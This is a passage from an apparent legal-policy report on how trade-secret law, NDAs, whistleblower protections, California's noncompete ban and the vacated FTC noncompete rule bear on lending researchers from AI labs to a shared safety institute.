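Littler argues that the decision should be limited to its facts, and few employers are likely to draft as carelessly as TGS did. xAI's catch-all is narrower, since it covers only non-public information that could hurt the company. A judge would probably enforce it to protect the proportions in a training recipe. The case would be harder if a lab used such a clause to stop a former employee from applying what she had learned about debugging. Hardly any of that knowledge is public, and all of it would help a competitor, but she could not do her job without it. A lab that overreaches may also lose the whole clause, as TGS did, and be left with only the trade-secret statutes.

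A seconded researcher still has her job, so she can rely on *Brown* less confidently than someone who has quit. But the court held the clauses in that case void from the beginning, so if her agreement were equally broad, she could argue that it never bound her.

### Whether secrecy rights help firms share

Although the law can hinder a joint body, there is a serious argument that it also makes sharing possible. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described the disclosure paradox: a buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no reason to pay. If Lab A offered to trade its finding for something Lab B knows, Lab B would reasonably ask what the finding was, and Lab A could not answer without giving it away.

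Legal protection helps with this problem, because an owner that can sue a recipient for misuse can more safely show the information first. Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, argues that trade-secret law encourages this kind of disclosure by letting an inventor sell an idea. Without it, Lemley thinks, companies would spend too much on guarding information with physical barriers and restrictive contracts. Lemley's argument depends on courts protecting only real secrets, since less knowledge would spread if they protected public information too.

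Lab B could sign an NDA before looking at Lab A's finding, but that alone may not solve Arrow's problem, because the information can spread to people who never signed. Lemley cites another legal scholar, Robert Bone, who doubts that trade-secret law is needed as a separate body of law. The best answer to Bone is that trade-secret law can cover people an NDA does not bind. If an engineer from Lab B passed the finding to a friend at a fourth company, Lab A would have no contract with that company but might still have a claim under the trade-secret statutes. In an institute with staff from several labs, that protection could determine whether a lab sends anyone.

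The labs' contracts are evidence against part of Lemley's case, the argument that trade-secret law replaces restrictive contracts. If it did, a company with strong statutory rights should need only modest ones. xAI is protected by both the federal and the California statutes, yet its agreement has a catch-all for any information that could help a competitor. OpenAI went further in a 2024 exit agreement that defined proprietary information to include staffing, contract provisions and "philosophies". Perhaps such contracts would be even broader without the statutes, but that is hard to test. Lawyers have little reason to draft narrowly, because the firm pays nothing extra to include another category when it hires someone, and employees seldom negotiate.

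Broad confidentiality agreements hinder unplanned sharing more than planned sharing, since a lab that wants to release a finding can permit it. But a researcher who hears a colleague describe an experiment that she knows will fail has to get permission from an officer of her company before she can say so, or keep quiet.

Recipients may be wary of hearing another lab's secrets because Lab B might already be working on the same problem as Lab A, which could later accuse it of copying. Investors often refuse to sign NDAs before hearing a pitch for a similar reason. So although secrecy rights make owners more willing to share information, they can also discourage others from receiving it. A contract with a clear purpose and a workable exception for independent research can reduce that reluctance.

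### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. According to the passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

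For example, a release that OpenAI (2024) gave a departing employee let the employee keep any vested equity in exchange for signing. The release became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days. It forbade disparaging statements reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, and a breach could let OpenAI take the equity back. Signers could still give information to government agencies, but they gave up any money that an agency might recover for them.

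Unlike an NDA, such a non-disparagement clause restricts opinions as well as information. A former employee could break it by criticising OpenAI over something they read in a newspaper.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never used the equity provision and that he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). But Gizmodo reported that his signature was on documents with similar provisions that Vox had obtained. Within days OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, released most former employees from it, and said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Anthropic had also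 used non-disparagement agreements. One of its founders, Sam McCandlish, said that it had never tied them to vested equity and that people who had signed one were free to say so.

Under OpenAI's release, the confidentiality agreement from an employee's first day remained in force. Former staff could now say that they distrusted the company's approach to safety, but they still could not reveal the internal results behind their distrust. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

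### What an NDA cannot forbid

Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), part of the DTSA, people are immune from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or if they include it in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that omits it from an employee's agreement cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee under the DTSA. The immunity provision does not mention breach of contract, but courts are often unwilling to enforce an NDA against someone who reported a crime.

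A broken detector does not in itself break the law. The researcher would have a better case for immunity if Lab A had told the public that the detector worked. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier model safety, forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models.

SB 53 also protects some warnings about danger even when nobody has broken the law. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. They may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The protection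 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that critics say late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards.

A researcher who works on detecting deception probably qualifies for protection under SB 53, and she remains Lab A's employee during the secondment. But the law protects reports about her own employer's activities, so it is much less clear that it would protect her if she learned at the institute that Lab B's model was dangerous and reported it. It would also be risky for her to assume that her manager at the institute counts as someone with authority over her. The manager directs her daily work, but the legislature appears to have had supervisors inside the developer in mind.

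Congress has passed no whistleblower law specific to AI. The main proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if no law had been broken and the danger fell below SB 53's threshold of deaths or damage. Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to Sayidali and colleagues, that version also covers contractors. In October 2026 the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the act.

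All these protections, including the proposed federal one, cover only reports to authorities or to people the law designates. None gives the researcher a right to share Lab A's confidential information with colleagues from Labs B and C, however useful it would be. If she reasonably believed that Lab A's model posed a catastrophic risk, she could report the unpublished finding to California's attorney general, but she would still need Lab A's permission to explain it to a colleague from Lab B.

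## California's ban on noncompete agreements

If Lab A refuses permission, its researcher can resign and take a job at Lab B. She would still have to keep the training change secret, but she could use her skill at debugging classifiers from her first day there. Lab A could use a noncompete to delay such a move by a year or so in many American states, but almost certainly not in California.

### What section 16600 forbids

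Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids a contract to the extent that it leaves anyone "restrained from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". The rule dates from 1872. Before then, California's courts upheld restraints they considered reasonable, as courts in many other states still do.

Employers nevertheless kept arguing that a modest noncompete should be valid, until the California Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008). When Raymond Edwards joined the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a tax manager in 1997, it made him promise that for eighteen months after leaving he would not do similar work for any client he had served in his last eighteen months there. For a year he also could not serve any other client of its Los Angeles office. He could still practise as an accountant and even take a job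 with a client. In 2002 the US government indicted Andersen during the Enron investigation, the firm began selling off its practice groups, and the bank HSBC offered Edwards a job. Andersen would release him from the noncompete only if he gave up his legal claims against the firm. He refused, Andersen dismissed him, and HSBC withdrew its offer.

Andersen argued that the statute banned only contracts that shut a person out of a profession entirely. The Ninth Circuit had read the statute similarly and upheld an agreement that required an IBM employee to forfeit stock options if he joined a competitor within six months. The California Supreme Court rejected this exception for narrow restraints. It reasoned that legislators could have written the law to ban only unreasonable noncompetes if they had wanted to.

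Lab A therefore could not save a noncompete by making it short or specific. A promise not to work on deception detection at another frontier lab for three months would be as void as a two-year ban on all AI work. A financial penalty for joining a rival would probably fail too. In 1965 the same court refused to let a company cut off a retired employee's pension for going to work for a competitor, and a lab that took back a researcher's vested equity for joining a rival would face the same objection. OpenAI's exit agreements raised a different question because they tied equity to silence, not to the choice of a new employer.

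*Edwards* did not settle whether an employer may enforce a noncompete that it needs to protect trade secrets, an exception that some older decisions mention. The California Court of Appeal's decision in *AMN Healthcare, Inc. v. Aya Healthcare Services, Inc.* (2018) suggests that employers don't need the exception, because a judge can forbid a former employee to use a trade secret unlawfully regardless of her contract. The opinion also treats section 16600 as protecting a former employee's work even when she uses information that is confidential but not a trade secret. Read literally, that would make an NDA much less effective once a researcher leaves. But the court was rejecting tort claims by a staffing company whose former recruiters had approached its nurses, and later judges may limit that reading to similar facts.

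### People who sell a business

The statutory exceptions cover people who sell a business or their ownership of one, and members of a partnership or limited liability company who leave or whose firm dissolves. A buyer who pays for a company's goodwill would get little for the money if the seller could then compete nearby. In one case that the *Edwards* court discussed, the judges enforced a noncompete against an employee who had sold all his shares in the business for $500,000 before losing his job.

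The exception for the sale of a business matters in AI because large labs buy start-ups. If a researcher founded a company and sold it to a lab, a noncompete in the sale agreement could bind her even in San Francisco. Holding some stock does not necessarily bring an ordinary employee within the exception. In *Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson* (1984), a medical group had required a doctor to buy shares that he would have to sell back when he left. The Court of Appeal treated the arrangement as a sham designed to get around the ban.

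### What the legislature added in 2024

A void noncompete can still keep an employee from changing jobs if she believes it is enforceable. She may turn down an offer without asking a lawyer, and a prospective employer may decide that hiring her is not worth a dispute. Until recently, a California employer risked little by leaving such a clause in its standard contract.

The legislature responded with two laws that took effect on January 1, 2024. Assembly Bill 1076 codified the *Edwards* decision in section 16600, as the law firm Horvitz & Levy explained in *Legislature codifies Supreme Court opinion on noncompete agreements* (2023). The amended section voids employment noncompetes "no matter how narrowly tailored" unless an exception applies.

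The same bill added section 16600.1, which makes it unlawful merely to include a void noncompete in an employment contract. Employers also had until February 14, 2024 to write individually to current staff, and to former staff employed after January 1, 2022, to tell them that any such clause was void. A violation counts as unfair competition, and public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each one, according to a guide by Vaquill, a legal-software company. A frontier lab could easily absorb that penalty for one contract, but less easily for several thousand.

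*Senate Bill No. 699* (2023) added section 16600.5, which makes a void noncompete unenforceable regardless of where and when the employee signed it, even if she worked outside California at the time. An employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation. The worker can sue for an injunction, damages or both, and can recover her legal fees if she wins.

California judges had already moved partly in this direction. In *Application Group, Inc. v. Hunter Group, Inc.* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that a consulting firm could not use its noncompetes to stop a California company from hiring consultants who lived in other states. Labor Code section 925 also limits an employer's power to make Californian employees litigate outside the state or under another state's law. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) identifies the main loophole as contracts that an employee negotiated with her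 own lawyer's help. Many senior AI researchers probably have such contracts, given what labs pay them.

Suppose Lab C, which has its headquarters in a state that enforces noncompetes, lends a researcher to the San Francisco institute. At the end of the year she resigns and joins Lab B. Section 16600.5 would give her a strong defence in a California court, and a claim against Lab C if it threatened to enforce her noncompete. A judge in Lab C's home state might not apply California law, so each side would have reason to file first.

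Lab A might instead try to recover the cost of the secondment if its researcher does not come back. But for contracts signed since the start of 2026, California's section 16608 generally bars terms that make workers repay their employer for leaving, with exceptions that include certain signing bonuses. Lab A would take much less legal risk by offering her a bonus, paid after she returns, than by requiring her to repay money if she doesn't.

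### Restraints while the researcher is still employed

Section 16600 protects people only after their employment ends, so it does not yet help a seconded researcher.

In *Angelica Textile Services, Inc. v. Park* (2013), the Court of Appeal held that section 16600 "does not affect limitations on an employee's conduct or duties while employed". Angelica, a commercial laundry company, had accused a former manager of helping to set up a competitor while he was still on its payroll. The National Law Review's *Covenants Not To Compete* (2013) treated the statute's effect on a current employee as a new question.

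The decision also helps an employer that cannot prove a trade secret. California's trade-secret statute displaces tort claims based on the same facts as a misappropriation claim. Gehring explains in a commentary for the law firm Epstein Becker Green that the statute does not displace contract claims. Nor does it displace tort claims that rest on a separate wrong. If Lab A's researcher broke a promise not to spend her evenings advising Lab B, Lab A could sue her for breach of contract without showing that she had revealed anything.

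In *Techno Lite v. Emcod* (2020), a California appeals court upheld a promise not to compete during employment. Two employees of Techno Lite, which sold lighting transformers, had started a similar business on the side. When the owners found out, they let both men stay on the understanding that the side business would not compete with theirs, Davis Wright Tremaine reports. It competed anyway, and in an email quoted by AALRR, one of the men, Drucker, warned that they had to be careful whom they contacted "until we leave here". They resigned in December 2013, and the trial court found them liable for fraud. The appeals court noted that the defendants had cited no case in which section 16600 invalidated a promise not to compete with a current employer, and that it had found none itself.

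Niesar's *Redundant “Suspenders” Support Punitive Damages* criticizes the decision, arguing that the court should have let the fraud claim drop and that its discussion of section 16600 goes wrong. The objection is of little help to a researcher who hopes to work for two labs at once, because the duty of loyalty would have restrained the two men even if they had promised nothing.

Lab A may therefore bar its researcher from working for, advising or starting a competing business during the twelve-month secondment. But it should define competing work carefully. She is assigned to work with people from Labs B and C on problems all three labs share, and a clause that forbade her to "assist" a competitor would prohibit that assignment. A better clause would permit the institute's agreed projects and prohibit work on any member lab's own products.

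She may still look for another job and interview with Lab B, but describing Lab A's unpublished finding at the interview would be disloyal.

Lab A also cannot easily prolong the restraint. Most California employees can resign whenever they like, so the researcher could leave in the sixth month and start at Lab B the next morning. Lab A could put her on a fixed-term contract for the length of the secondment. A California judge can, in limited circumstances, stop someone with exceptional skills from working elsewhere until such a contract ends, provided that it guarantees a minimum level of pay. Film studios and record companies have used this rule against performers. It would be unusual for an AI lab to use it against a safety researcher, and doing so might make it harder to persuade the next person to volunteer.

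Labs B and C may want a restraint of their own, keeping her off competing projects at Lab A for some months after she returns. Lab A can arrange this itself, because an employer decides what its staff work on. If she made the promise to the institute instead, section 16600 would probably void it, because it would keep her from part of her profession after her work for the institute had ended.

### Agreements not to hire each other's staff

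During a year-long secondment, Labs B and C can watch Lab A's researcher at work and learn far more about her than they would from an interview. Lab A may worry that they will hire her. The members of a joint body could respond with a no-hire agreement, which bars each member from employing another's staff, even those who apply unprompted. A non-solicitation agreement is milder and bars members only from approaching another's staff first.

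The main California decision on no-hire clauses is *VL Systems, Inc. v. Unisen, Inc.* (2007). VL Systems, a consultancy, agreed to help a client move to a new server, a job it expected to take 16 hours. The client promised not to hire any VL Systems employee for a year afterwards, or to pay 60% of that person's new annual salary if it did. It then hired an engineer who had answered its online advertisement. He had joined VL Systems after the server project ended, so he had not worked on it. VL Systems billed the client $60,000, and the trial judge awarded VL Systems $28,500.

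The Court of Appeal reversed the award. The clause limited the job prospects of every VL Systems employee without their knowledge or consent, and a client facing a $60,000 charge would prefer another applicant. But the court did not decide whether a clause would be valid if it covered only soliciting employees who had worked for the client. It also distinguished an earlier case in which a hospital staffing company had enforced a no-hire clause limited to the people it had supplied. A clause that covered only seconded researchers would be much more like the staffing company's clause.

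*AMN Healthcare* makes it less certain that even a narrow clause is enforceable. AMN placed nurses in hospitals on thirteen-week assignments. Its recruiters had promised not to solicit any AMN employee, including nurses on assignment, for at least a year after leaving. Four recruiters went to a competitor, Aya, and recruited some of those nurses. The court held the promise void because recruiting nurses was the recruiters' profession. It barred AMN from enforcing the clause against any former California employee, and AMN had to pay the other side's legal fees. The judges also doubted that *Loral v. Moyes* was still good law. That 1985 decision upheld a former executive's promise not to raid his old company's staff because the promise was reasonable, but *Edwards* later rejected reasonableness as the test.

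A promise not to recruit former colleagues would restrain an AI researcher less than it would a professional recruiter, because recruiting is not her job. It is unclear whether that difference is enough to make the promise enforceable.

A no-hire agreement between labs is a contract between businesses, unlike the promises that the nurses' recruiters and Edwards made to an employer. The California Supreme Court has since adopted a more lenient test for contracts between businesses. Forward, a drug company, was developing a treatment with Ixchel when it settled a patent dispute with Biogen. Forward accepted $1.25 billion from Biogen and agreed to stop working with anyone on drugs with a particular active ingredient. Ixchel argued that this promise was void under *Edwards*. In *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen, Inc*, Justice Liu (2020) wrote for a unanimous court that judges should apply a rule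 of reason to such contracts, asking whether the restraint harms competition more than it helps. Restraints of this kind can let firms combine complementary abilities and protect their research from exploitation by a partner. Liu left the strict rule in place for noncompetes that apply after a job ends.

It is unclear which of the two rules applies to a no-hire agreement between labs. The labs would argue that it is a business contract supporting the kind of collaboration *Ixchel* was meant to protect. A researcher whom Lab B turned away would reply that the contract restrains her, and that the strict rule exists to protect workers' mobility. The 2024 amendments help her, because section 16600 now provides that it is not limited to contracts to which the restrained person is a party. She probably has the better argument against a ban on hiring. The labs have a stronger case for a ban on soliciting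 researchers during the secondment, since they could still apply on their own.

Federal antitrust law also limits agreements between companies not to recruit each other's staff. In September 2010 the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to cold-call one another's employees. The department considered these agreements unlawful in themselves because the companies did not need them for any genuine joint work. All six settled immediately and accepted a five-year ban on such agreements. Their employees then brought a class action, which Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel agreed in 2015 to settle for $415 million.

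The government's settlement permitted promises not to solicit staff where a legitimate collaboration reasonably required them, and it listed joint projects and shared facilities as examples. The companies had to put such a promise in a signed document that identified the collaboration, covered only employees likely to be directly involved, and set an end date. The settlement bound only the companies that signed it and has long expired, but its conditions are a sensible starting point for an AI safety institute. Under those conditions, Labs B and C could promise not to approach the researcher while she is on secondment, but they could not refuse her if she applied.

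### Whether noncompete law changes how people move

Many lawyers and economists credit the ban with part of Silicon Valley's success. Ronald Gilson, a law professor, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999). He compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston, which had been a serious competitor before it fell behind. Gilson thought the difference began with the law. California, unlike Massachusetts, did not enforce noncompetes, so its engineers could take what they knew to new companies, and a culture of changing jobs developed as a result. AnnaLee Saxenian had attributed the difference to culture, with Californian engineers changing jobs freely and Boston's staying loyal to large firms.

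Gilson's argument is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two regions that differed in many other ways, including their universities, investors and dependence on military contracts. California's rule had also been in place since 1872, so nobody could compare Silicon Valley before and after the rule was adopted.

In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer used monthly data from a large government household survey to measure job changes directly among college-educated men in the computer industry. Living in Silicon Valley raised the chance of changing employer in a given month by about 0.8 percentage points, or about 40% of the sample's average rate. Computer workers elsewhere in California moved about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which favours state law over the valley's own culture as the explanation.

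Outside the computer industry, however, they found no more movement in California than in other states. The ban covers nearly every occupation, so it cannot be enough by itself to make people change jobs. They suggest that rapid movement is especially valuable in computing, where many firms try competing designs and workers can quickly move to the firms whose designs succeed. AI research seems to fit that description.

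Michigan provided a better test when its legislators repealed the state's longstanding ban on noncompetes in 1985, apparently by accident, as part of a broader reform of antitrust law. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to follow inventors before and after the repeal. They compared Michigan with states that continued not to enforce noncompetes, to remove trends common to all of them. Inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to those states. The drop was larger among inventors with firm-specific skills and those in narrow technical fields.

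Patent records show a move only if the inventor obtains another patent at the new firm, so the study misses people who moved and then stopped patenting. It also could not identify which inventors had signed a noncompete. Michigan's dependence on car manufacturing further complicates the findings, though the study adjusted for changes in that industry.

*Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), by Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei, uses every change in state noncompete law between 1991 and 2014 to measure the effect on patenting. When a state made noncompetes easier to enforce by an average amount, patenting fell by 16–19% over the following ten years. In theory, enforcement could instead increase innovation, because a firm that expects to lose its researchers may spend less on research. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, particularly for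 AI labs that keep their best methods secret. A firm that can no longer hold on to its staff might also patent an invention it would otherwise have kept secret, which would raise the count without any new discovery. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei tested for this and concluded that the loss of innovation was real.

There is also evidence in favor of noncompetes. Jessica Jeffers, in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (2024), found that stricter enforcement of noncompetes led established firms in knowledge-intensive industries to invest more, though fewer people founded new firms. Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman argue in *The Case for Noncompetes* (2020) that researchers have read too much into the comparisons with California and Michigan, partly because Californian employers can retain people in other ways, such as deferred pay and trade-secret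 lawsuits. Overall, the evidence that noncompetes reduce mobility is stronger than the evidence for any claim about how much innovation a ban produces.

### From permanent moves to secondments

All of these studies concern people who changed employers permanently. A noncompete affects whether someone can leave against her employer's wishes, whereas a secondment requires the employer's agreement. Banning noncompetes therefore does not directly make labs lend researchers, and the 8% fall in Michigan cannot be used to estimate how many more secondments a ban would bring.

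An engineer who joins a competitor can use her general skill for its benefit for years, whereas a seconded researcher shares what her home firm permits with people from several labs for a limited time, then takes what she has learned back with her. The innovation studies measure the exchange of knowledge through job changes and may overstate or understate the exchange through secondments.

The ban could still affect secondments indirectly, by making labs either less or more willing to lend researchers. A California lab cannot stop a seconded researcher from resigning to join someone she met at the institute, which is a reason to lend fewer people or less valuable ones. But the lab already loses staff to competitors, so lending someone adds less to its risk than it would in a state that enforces noncompetes. The researcher also has more bargaining power. In Michigan, noncompetes limited the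 mobility of narrow specialists most, and an expert in detecting deception is a narrow specialist. In California, she can credibly threaten to leave Lab A unless it lends her to the institute.

Measuring which effect is larger would require comparing labs under different noncompete laws, but there are few frontier labs, and most of the American ones have their headquarters in California.

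## The vacated federal noncompete rule and the law outside California

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce US competition law, voted to ban nearly all noncompetes nationwide. A court set the rule aside before it took effect, so a noncompete may still bind a researcher outside California, depending on where she works.

### What the rule would have banned

The FTC's *Non-Compete Clause Rule* (2024) would have banned employers from entering into new noncompetes with any worker, including contractors, interns and unpaid volunteers. It would also have made most existing noncompetes unenforceable and required employers to tell their workers so. It would still have allowed people who sold a business to promise not to compete with the buyer.

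Employers could also have kept their existing noncompetes with senior executives, meaning people in policy-making positions who earned at least $151,164 a year. The Commission thought executives were less likely to suffer serious harm from noncompetes. Many AI researchers earn far more than the threshold, but few make policy for a whole company. The rule would have released most researchers from their noncompetes, though perhaps not a lab's chief scientist.

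The ban covered any term of employment that "prohibits" a worker from taking a new job or starting a business after she leaves, "penalizes" her for doing so, or "functions to prevent" her from doing so. A term that charged her $50,000 for joining a competitor would have counted as a penalty, and so would one that paid severance only if she stayed out of the industry.

The words "functions to prevent" extended the rule to some NDAs. An ordinary promise to keep certain information from competitors would have remained valid, but an NDA would have counted as a noncompete if nobody who obeyed it could work in the same field. The Commission took one of its examples from *Brown v. TGS*, the California case about a trader whose contract covered anything "usable in" his industry. An NDA would not have counted as a noncompete if it left out a worker's general knowledge and skill, including skill gained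 on the job, and anything that other employers could readily find out. Some employers objected that *Brown* was an outlier and that such a vague test would discourage even careful NDAs. The Commission replied that courts already decide such questions case by case. Its test would have given workers in every state roughly the protection that *Brown* gives Californians.

### The Commission's estimates and their critics

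About 30 million Americans, nearly one worker in five, are subject to a noncompete, according to the FTC (2024) announcement of the rule. The Commission expected the ban to raise the average worker's earnings by $524 a year and to increase new business formation by 2.7%, or more than 8,500 businesses a year. It also predicted an average of 17,000 to 29,000 more patents a year over the first decade. According to an FTC fact sheet, the annual increase would grow from 3,000–5,000 patents in the first year to 30,000–53,000 in the tenth.

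These figures come from studies of states that had made noncompetes somewhat easier or harder to enforce. The Commission based its main estimate on the effect of an average-sized change in state law, and it also scaled that effect up to match a near-total ban. The Texas judge who later struck down the rule objected that no state had enacted such a broad ban, so comparisons between state policies could not justify one. The Commission argued that it had probably underestimated the benefits, because its ban would be a much larger change than any in the studies. But effects need not grow in proportion to the change, and some noncompetes may do more good than harm.

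Other critics thought firms would train workers less if they could not keep them. The FTC conceded it could not tell which kind of training would decline. It would be a saving if firms gave less basic instruction because they could hire experienced people more easily, but a decline in advanced training would be a loss.

AI labs would probably care most about the objection that, without noncompetes, employers would turn to trade-secret lawsuits or tell their own staff less. One commenter estimated that each lawsuit would cost between $550,000 and $7.4 million. The Commission cited recent evidence that banning noncompetes does not increase trade-secret litigation, but it found no data on whether firms become more secretive with their staff. Such secrecy would matter for secondments, because if a lab kept its training methods from its own safety researchers, the researchers it lent would know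 less.

### How the rule ended

Ryan, a tax consultancy, sued in Texas on the day the Commission adopted the rule, and the US Chamber of Commerce joined the case. Employers also sued in Pennsylvania and Florida. In July 2024 the Pennsylvania judge refused to suspend the rule for a tree-care company, concluding that the Commission probably had the power to issue it. On August 15 the Florida judge blocked enforcement against a property company, reasoning that Congress had to authorise a rule of such economic importance more clearly. Five days later Judge Ada Brown in Texas set the rule aside nationwide.

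Her decision, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, depended on her reading of two sections of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914. Section 5 empowers the Commission to prevent "unfair methods of competition", which it normally does by bringing cases against individual firms. Section 6(g) lets it make "rules and regulations" to carry out the Act. The Commission argued that the two sections together allowed it to declare noncompetes unfair by a general rule.

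Brown held that section 6(g) covers only housekeeping rules, such as those on the agency's own procedures. It comes seventh in a list of twelve mostly investigative powers, and Congress attached no penalty for breaking a rule made under it. For its first 48 years the Commission disclaimed any power to make binding rules of this sort. Congress expressly granted such a power in 1975, but only for "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", a separate category from unfair methods of competition.

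The best precedent for the Commission is a 1973 decision in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that section 6(g) permits binding rules. The 1975 law also left unchanged "any authority" the Commission had over unfair competition, but Brown replied that these words did not grant it any. She also found the rule arbitrary because the Commission had not adequately explained why it banned nearly all noncompetes instead of targeting harmful ones.

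The Commission appealed in October 2024, as McDermott's *The FTC's strategy on noncompetes in 2026* recounts. After President Trump took office, the Commission's new leadership asked for two pauses in the Texas appeal, the National Law Review reports. On September 5, 2025, the Commission voted 3–1 to drop that appeal and the one in Florida, according to the FTC. As a result, no appeals court decided whether Brown was right about section 6(g).

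Chairman Ferguson called the rule's illegality "patently obvious" (*Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). He agreed that noncompetes can be "pernicious", but thought the Commission should challenge unlawful ones case by case and leave legislation to Congress and the states. He wrote that the rule had not protected a single worker, and complained that the Commission had brought only four cases against noncompetes in four years under President Biden.

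Slaughter (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, answered that the majority was giving up a rule covering nearly all workers in return for "a one-off settlement" and a request for information. More than 25,000 of the 26,000 public comments had supported a ban. She also argued that the Commission could not lawfully abandon a rule by withdrawing from litigation, and had to ask for public comment first. That argument is hard to defend, since a court had already set the rule aside and agencies have wide discretion over whether to appeal. Her point about scale is stronger, because each settlement frees the workers of only one company.

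### Enforcement case by case

The settlement she meant was with Gateway, a pet-cremation company. Since 2019 it had required nearly all new hires to promise not to work in pet cremation anywhere in the United States for a year after leaving, according to Cooley's *FTC Shifts to Case-by-Case Scrutiny of Noncompete Agreements* (2025). The agreements bound more than 1,780 employees, none of them in California. The Commission announced the case on September 4, 2025, the day before it dropped its appeals, and issued the final order that November. Gateway had to stop enforcing the agreements, notify its workers and report on its compliance for ten years.

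Debevoise's *FTC Drops Noncompete Rule Challenge, Shifts to Case-by-Case Enforcement* (2025) notes that the order does not treat certain agreements as noncompetes when they accompany a grant of equity to directors, officers or senior employees. Paul Weiss' *FTC Enforcement Action Targets Broad-Based Non-Compete Agreements* concludes that the order mainly helps lower-level hourly staff. Labs routinely pay researchers partly in equity, so a similar order against a lab could leave its most senior researchers bound by those equity-linked agreements.

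In December 2025 the FTC acted against Adamas, which supplies cleaners, security guards and front-desk staff to buildings. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Steps Up Targeted Enforcement Against Employee Noncompetes* explains that Adamas's no-hire agreements required certain employers in New Jersey and New York City to pay a penalty if they hired its workers. The members of a joint body might want a similar clause for seconded staff, though Adamas's workers were mostly low-paid.

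The Commission then acted against Rollins, which owns the pest-control company Orkin. The FTC alleged in April 2026 that Rollins typically barred departing workers from pest control for two years within 75 miles of one of its branches. The final order of June 22, 2026, frees more than 18,000 employees from their noncompetes, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes order requiring pest-control giant to drop noncompetes* (2026). Rollins may still sign new noncompetes with senior leaders. WorldatWork reports that Rollins had already begun dropping existing noncompetes in 2025, so the order probably changed less than one would expect from the number of employees covered.

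None of these cases involved research staff. A lab's narrow noncompete for well-paid researchers would be much harder to challenge, because the lab could point to real trade secrets and to employees with the bargaining power to refuse the terms.

### What the rule would have done for a seconded researcher

The rule would have changed almost nothing during a secondment. It covered restraints on work that begins after a job ends, and Lab A's researcher has not left hers. The FTC deliberately excluded bans on working for a competitor while still employed, and contracts in which a worker agrees to stay for a set period. Lab A could still have refused to lend her or called her back early. She would have had no more right to tell Labs B and C about the unpublished finding than she has now.

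The rule might have limited what the institute could ask her to sign. After commenters warned that an early draft missed workers whom one employer hires and another borrows, the Commission changed its definitions to cover them. A promise to the institute that she would not join Lab B after the secondment would therefore have been a noncompete. The rule probably would not have treated a promise to stay off certain projects when she returned to Lab A the same way, because the Commission had concluded that "cooling off" policies, which keep former state officials away from specific projects they handled in office, do not stop anyone from changing jobs.

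But the institute might have been outside the Commission's jurisdiction. The Act covers a corporation only if it does business for its own profit or that of its members. Tax-exempt status does not settle the question, because the Commission also considers whether an organisation actually serves a public purpose and whether private parties profit from it. The Commission would probably lack jurisdiction over a charity that published all its safety tests, but might have it over a body that gave its member labs a commercial advantage.

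The rule also would not have covered an agreement between the labs not to hire each other's staff, because it did not apply to restraints between businesses. The Commission can challenge such agreements without the rule, as the Adamas case shows.

The rule would have helped her if she later resigned. Suppose she worked for Lab A in New York and had signed a one-year noncompete. Under the rule, she could have started at Lab B's San Francisco office the next day, bound only by trade-secret law and a reasonable NDA. The rule would not have helped her join a lab in London, because it covered only restraints on work in the United States.

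Lab A could also have delayed her with garden leave, a notice period in which a departing employee is paid but kept away from work and from rivals. The Commission did not count this as a noncompete if she remained employed on the same pay, but it would have if her job had ended and the payments depended on her not joining a competitor.

### Washington, New York and Florida

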